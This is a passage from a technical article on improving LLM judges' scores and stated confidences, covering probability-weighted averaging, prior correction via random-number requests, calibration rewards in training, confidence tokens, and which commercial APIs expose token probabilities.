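Ties account for almost all of the gain from using the mean. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the mean was 72% accurate on those pairs. A tie earns half credit, so using the mean there adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50) = 3.7 percentage points of the total gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 points out of 7.1.

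A finer scale did not have the same effect. When GPT-4o scored from 1 to 99, its most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. We would expect this if the judge kept using a few favoured numbers.

Averaging helped less after the judges had explained their reasoning. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Once a model has reasoned to a conclusion, it gives little probability to any other score, so the mean is close to the score it writes. All four judges did best with the mean and no reasoning. These judges are old models that gave only brief explanations, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

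Averaging can also make a judge's scores more consistent with its direct comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had judges score answers separately and compare them in pairs. They counted a conflict if the judge preferred the lower-scored answer, preferred one of two equally scored answers, or declared a tie between answers with different scores. Their method asks the judge for a score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 5, averages the possible scores weighted by their token probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, conflicts fell from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%.

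Some of this improvement may come from having fewer ties. If a judge gives two answers equal scores but prefers one of them, moving the scores apart at random would resolve the conflict half the time. Wang, Zhang and Choi provide stronger evidence for averaging, because they give ties half credit and compare the scores with human preferences.

Anyone who copies the formula from *TrustJudge* (ICLR 2026) should check two details. To convert scores from 1–100 to 1–5, it multiplies the average by 4/99, which turns a perfect 100 into 4.04 instead of 5. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it would make a threshold of 4.5 unreachable. The formula also applies the softmax function to probabilities, although the accompanying text describes logits. Taken literally, it would produce an average of about 51 when the judge is certain that an answer deserves 90 out of 100.

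### Averaging the digits of a confidence

The same idea works for stated confidence, with a complication when the model writes one digit at a time. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska and colleagues calculate

confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

where each average weights the digits from 0 to 9 by their token probabilities. Suppose a model writes 95, after giving 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3 as the first digit. After the 9, it gives 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2. The weighted confidence is 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91.

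The formula treats the two digits as independent, but the second depends on the first. If the model had started with an 8, it might have given 5 and 0 equal probabilities as the next digit. The exact average would then be 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 82.5 = 90.55. Calculating it requires a separate run for each possible first digit, because an API normally returns probabilities only for the text the model wrote. The error is usually small because the tens digit matters most.

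A confidence of 100 causes a larger error, because the formula has no term for a third digit. Suppose a model writes 95, but had given a probability of 0.2 to "1" as the first digit of 100. The formula treats that 1 as a tens digit and returns 10 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1) + 5 = 79, when the true average is 96. Qwen3 32B never wrote 100 on the film reviews described earlier, but the formula would need a separate term for 100 if a model favoured it.

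These are the results for Qwen3 32B, averaged over four classification datasets except in the first row:

| Measure | Confidence as written | Digit-weighted confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct values per dataset | at most 12 | at least 630 |
| Share of the five most common values | 92% | 1% |
| Stepwise area under the accuracy curve | 0.713 | 0.736 |
| AUROC | 0.661 | 0.670 |
| Calibration error | 0.235 | 0.234 |

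On the film reviews, an operator who needed 98% accuracy could now reject 28.1% of the sentences instead of 39.7%. The stepwise area rose by 2.3 points, which matches the gain Merdjanovska and colleagues got by averaging four sampled confidences, but this method used about a quarter of the compute. AUROC rose by only 0.9 points, so the ranking improved little and the main benefit was a wider choice of thresholds. The calibration error hardly changed because averaging doesn't correct the level of the confidences.

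### Measuring the prior and dividing it out

To correct the level, an operator needs an estimate of the prior. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) obtain one by asking the judge for random numbers on the same scale as its scores. They had ChatGPT write 100 versions of the request, kept the ten that the judge found most predictable, and averaged the judge's token probabilities for each number. For every score y, they then calculated

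correction(y) = log(1 ÷ number of scores) − log(prior(y))

The correction is positive for numbers the judge picks too rarely and negative for its favourites. During grading, Asato and colleagues added λ × correction(y) to the logit of each score y, converted the results to probabilities and took the mean. Setting λ to 1 divides by the prior, as in the essay example. Setting it to 0.5 divides by the square root of the prior, which would lower that judge's mean from 6.85 to 6.57. They chose λ for each judge and task using labelled examples.

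They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One version of the method used the plain request for a random number, and another put the grading instructions before the request. They compared both versions with distribution calibration (the reweighting method described earlier) and contextual calibration, a 2021 method that estimates the prior by giving the judge the usual prompt with a placeholder such as "N/A" instead of the text to grade. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores.

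| Task | No correction | Distribution calibration | Contextual calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers with grading instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.610 | 0.681 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.558 | 0.628 | 0.581 | 0.617 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.322 | 0.368 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Helpfulness of assistant answers | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.138 |

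The first column already uses the mean of the score distribution, so the other columns show what each correction adds to averaging.

Most of the gain on sentence similarity comes from one judge:

| Judge | No correction | Contextual calibration | Random numbers with grading instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.075 | 0.315 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.636 | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.770 | 0.783 | 0.789 |
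| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.821 |

Llama accounts for about 80% of the improvement. Its scores were almost unrelated to the human scores before the correction, and were still the worst of the five after it. Without Llama, the average rises only from 0.755 to 0.776, and contextual calibration does almost as well, at 0.773. An operator would gain more by replacing Llama with one of the other judges than by correcting it.

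The correction had a clearer effect on the level of the scores. With the grading instructions included, it reduced the average squared error from 3.01 to 1.57 on sentence similarity and from 2.15 to 1.02 on summaries. Contextual calibration reduced these errors to 1.49 and 1.40. On assistant answers, the random-number method hardly changed the error (1.75 to 1.69), and contextual calibration raised it to 1.87.

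### Does a random-number request measure the right prior?

Dividing by the wrong prior can make the scores worse. Suppose the essay judge, when asked for a random number, had picked 5, 6, 7 and 8 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing its reports by these probabilities would raise the mean from 6.85 to 7.18, further from the 6.3 that the evidence supports.

Something similar seems to have happened with the assistant answers. The judges overused 3 more than any other score, as described earlier, but they did not favour it in their random numbers, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task to the judges' limited ability. The judges were certainly weak, but the correction also made their main bias worse.

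The mismatch would probably be worse on a scale from 0 to 100, because tuned models avoid round numbers when picking at random but overuse them when grading. If a judge asked for a random number picks 90 with a probability of 0.0001, about a hundredth of the uniform share, a full correction would multiply the weight of a 90 by about 100. These experiments didn't test this case, because all their scales had five or six scores.

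Putting the grading instructions before the request for a random number changed the measured preferences considerably and improved the average correlation on three of the four tasks. This supports the earlier conclusion that the prior depends on the task, but the judge is still choosing a random number instead of grading.

Contextual calibration has the model give an actual grade, which is the safer test suggested earlier, but the placeholder can itself justify a particular grade. A judge may rightly give a summary that reads "N/A" the lowest score, and two sentences that both read "N/A" are identical, so they deserve a top score for similarity. Dividing by these answers would remove good judgements along with the prior. An operator could try several placeholders, or random texts of the right length, and check whether they give similar results.

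The strength of the correction is also hard to set. Some models almost never choose certain numbers at random, so the logarithm in the formula can become very large. Asato and colleagues limit it by raising any probability below one in a trillion to that value, but the largest correction on a five-point scale is still 26 logits. When they allowed values of λ up to 10 instead of 1, Qwen's correlation on summaries fell from 0.490 to 0.300 with the task-conditioned method, because the value that worked best on the labelled examples did not work on the test set. Using all 100 versions of the request instead of ten made little difference in most cases.

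A prior that matches how often the work deserves each score is worth keeping, as in the first section, even if it can be measured perfectly. The correction replaces the prior with a uniform one, so it suits work whose quality is spread evenly over the scale. Distribution calibration uses the frequencies of human scores instead. That is better in principle, but the method lowered the average correlation on all four tasks.

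### Training a model to state better confidences

Changing the model itself avoids the need to correct its output. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a wrong answer gets the same reward however confident the model was. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that such training raised the average stated confidence of Qwen3 8B and increased its overconfidence on competition maths from 0.312 to 0.362.

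A calibration reward adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence. A common version is

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 earns −0.90, while one with a confidence of 0.30 earns −0.09. For a given answer, the model earns most on average by stating its true probability of being right, so in theory this reward should correct both the level and the spread of the confidences.

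In practice, it corrects the level much more than the spread. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3 8B on maths problems with the reward above. Its average calibration error on eight sets of maths problems fell from 0.344 to 0.145. But three values still made up 68% of its confidences, and the average confidence differed by only about 10 points between two test sets whose accuracies were 39 points apart. That ratio corresponds to an s of about 0.25 in the formula for the hard–easy effect.

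They explain this by how the training works. The push towards or away from a particular value is

push = (probability of stating the value) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right, and states a confidence of 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.40 with probability 0.01. The 0.40 is correct, but the push towards it is only 0.003. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong. The model also learns only from confidences it states, and with eight attempts per question, it would state 0.40 at least once on only 8% of such questions. A model may still be able to escape its favoured numbers, but these two effects would make the escape slow.

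Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore widen the range of confidences before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, a right answer has a target of 0.65 and a wrong one has a target of 0.15. They then fine-tune the model on 349 examples for each of 100 target values. The model learns only the confidence from wrong answers, so it doesn't learn to imitate faulty reasoning.

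The table shows the maths results for five kinds of calibration reward, with and without this preparation. The effective number of values here is e raised to the entropy in nats, a slightly different measure from the one used earlier for tied scores.

| Reward | Share of top three values | With preparation | Effective number of values | With preparation | AUROC | With preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
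| RLCR (the formula above) | 68% | 21% | 6.9 | 49.4 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| ReDoubt | 92% | 24% | 3.5 | 32.0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| CoCA | 77% | 30% | 4.9 | 26.2 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| DCPO | 81% | 42% | 4.4 | 27.1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| C3RL (0–9 scale) | 96% | 71% | 2.0 | 5.7 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The higher AUROC shows that the new values carry information. The wider spread alone would be weak evidence of this, because the fine-tuning examples were chosen to produce it. On eight sets of general questions, AUROC also rose for all five rewards, but usually by less.

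Fine-tuning without the reinforcement learning was less reliable. It raised AUROC on maths from 0.72 to 0.80 but lowered it on the general questions from 0.66 to 0.61. On one set of easy maths problems, the model was right 95% of the time, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.31. An error that large must be mostly underconfidence, since a model with 95% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 5 points on average. Balanced training examples had replaced a prior that favoured high confidence with one that was too low for easy questions. Reinforcement learning with the RLCR reward brought the error back to 0.03.

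In other experiments, calibration rewards had mixed effects on stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a 437-step training run in which a Qwen model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little to tune the settings, so the failure shows only that calibration isn't automatic. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), by contrast, most wrong answers had low confidence after calibration training, and confidence in right answers no longer clustered at the maximum.

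### Replacing the written number

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, tested whether averaging over the digits still helps after training. They used Qwen3 8B and confidences with one decimal place, such as 0.9, with a separate term for a confidence of 1. These are the results for maths. The thresholds are the distinct confidence values the model wrote.

| Training | Thresholds | AUROC, as written | AUROC, digits averaged | Calibration error, as written | Calibration error, digits averaged |
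|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 0.644 | 0.765 | 0.472 | 0.442 |
| Correctness reward only | 21 | 0.775 | 0.864 | 0.199 | 0.192 |
| RLCR | 15 | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.159 | 0.163 |
| DCPO | 22 | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.217 | 0.188 |

Averaging improved the ranking in every row but improved calibration much less, as with the digit-weighted confidences above. Training reduced the number of thresholds, even when the reward included calibration. The correctness reward lowered the calibration error here, apparently because accuracy rose from 44% to 71%, which brought it closer to the already high confidence.

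Fan and colleagues propose that the model should not write a number at all. They add two special tokens to its vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate

confidence = P(high) ÷ (P(high) + P(low))

This value varies continuously, so training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to happen to output a better number. The method produced 372 thresholds in maths and 932 in programming. In one maths run, its AUROC was 0.933 and its calibration error 0.094, compared with 0.837 and 0.167 for RLCR. The low calibration error depended on the direct training. When Fan and colleagues kept the two tokens but trained them only through a reward, the error was 0.262.

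### Which models reveal their token probabilities?

All these methods except training written confidences require token probabilities when the model is in use. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these in full, but they are often unavailable for the newest commercial models.

OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 nano can return the 20 most likely tokens at each step, according to a developer in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. Twenty tokens are enough for a scale from 0 to 9 but may omit some scores on a scale from 0 to 100. For the GPT-5 series, another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models". EvoLink, which sells access to AI models, says GPT-6 Astra also rejects requests for them. Developers can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can in GPT-6.1 Terra,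 GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but an operator would have to test whether these models then return token probabilities.

Google added log probabilities to its Vertex AI service in July 2025, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reports that the feature works with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Another developer reports in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro worked at first but later returned an error. Merdjanovska and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude among the models whose APIs don't return token probabilities.

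Without token probabilities, an operator can still estimate the mean by asking for the same score many times at a temperature of 1, but this takes many more calls. It would take about 50 calls per essay to make the difference between the first essay's mean of 6.85 and the second's 7.19 twice its standard error. Dividing by the prior is even harder, because a score that never appears in the sample has no measured probability to divide.
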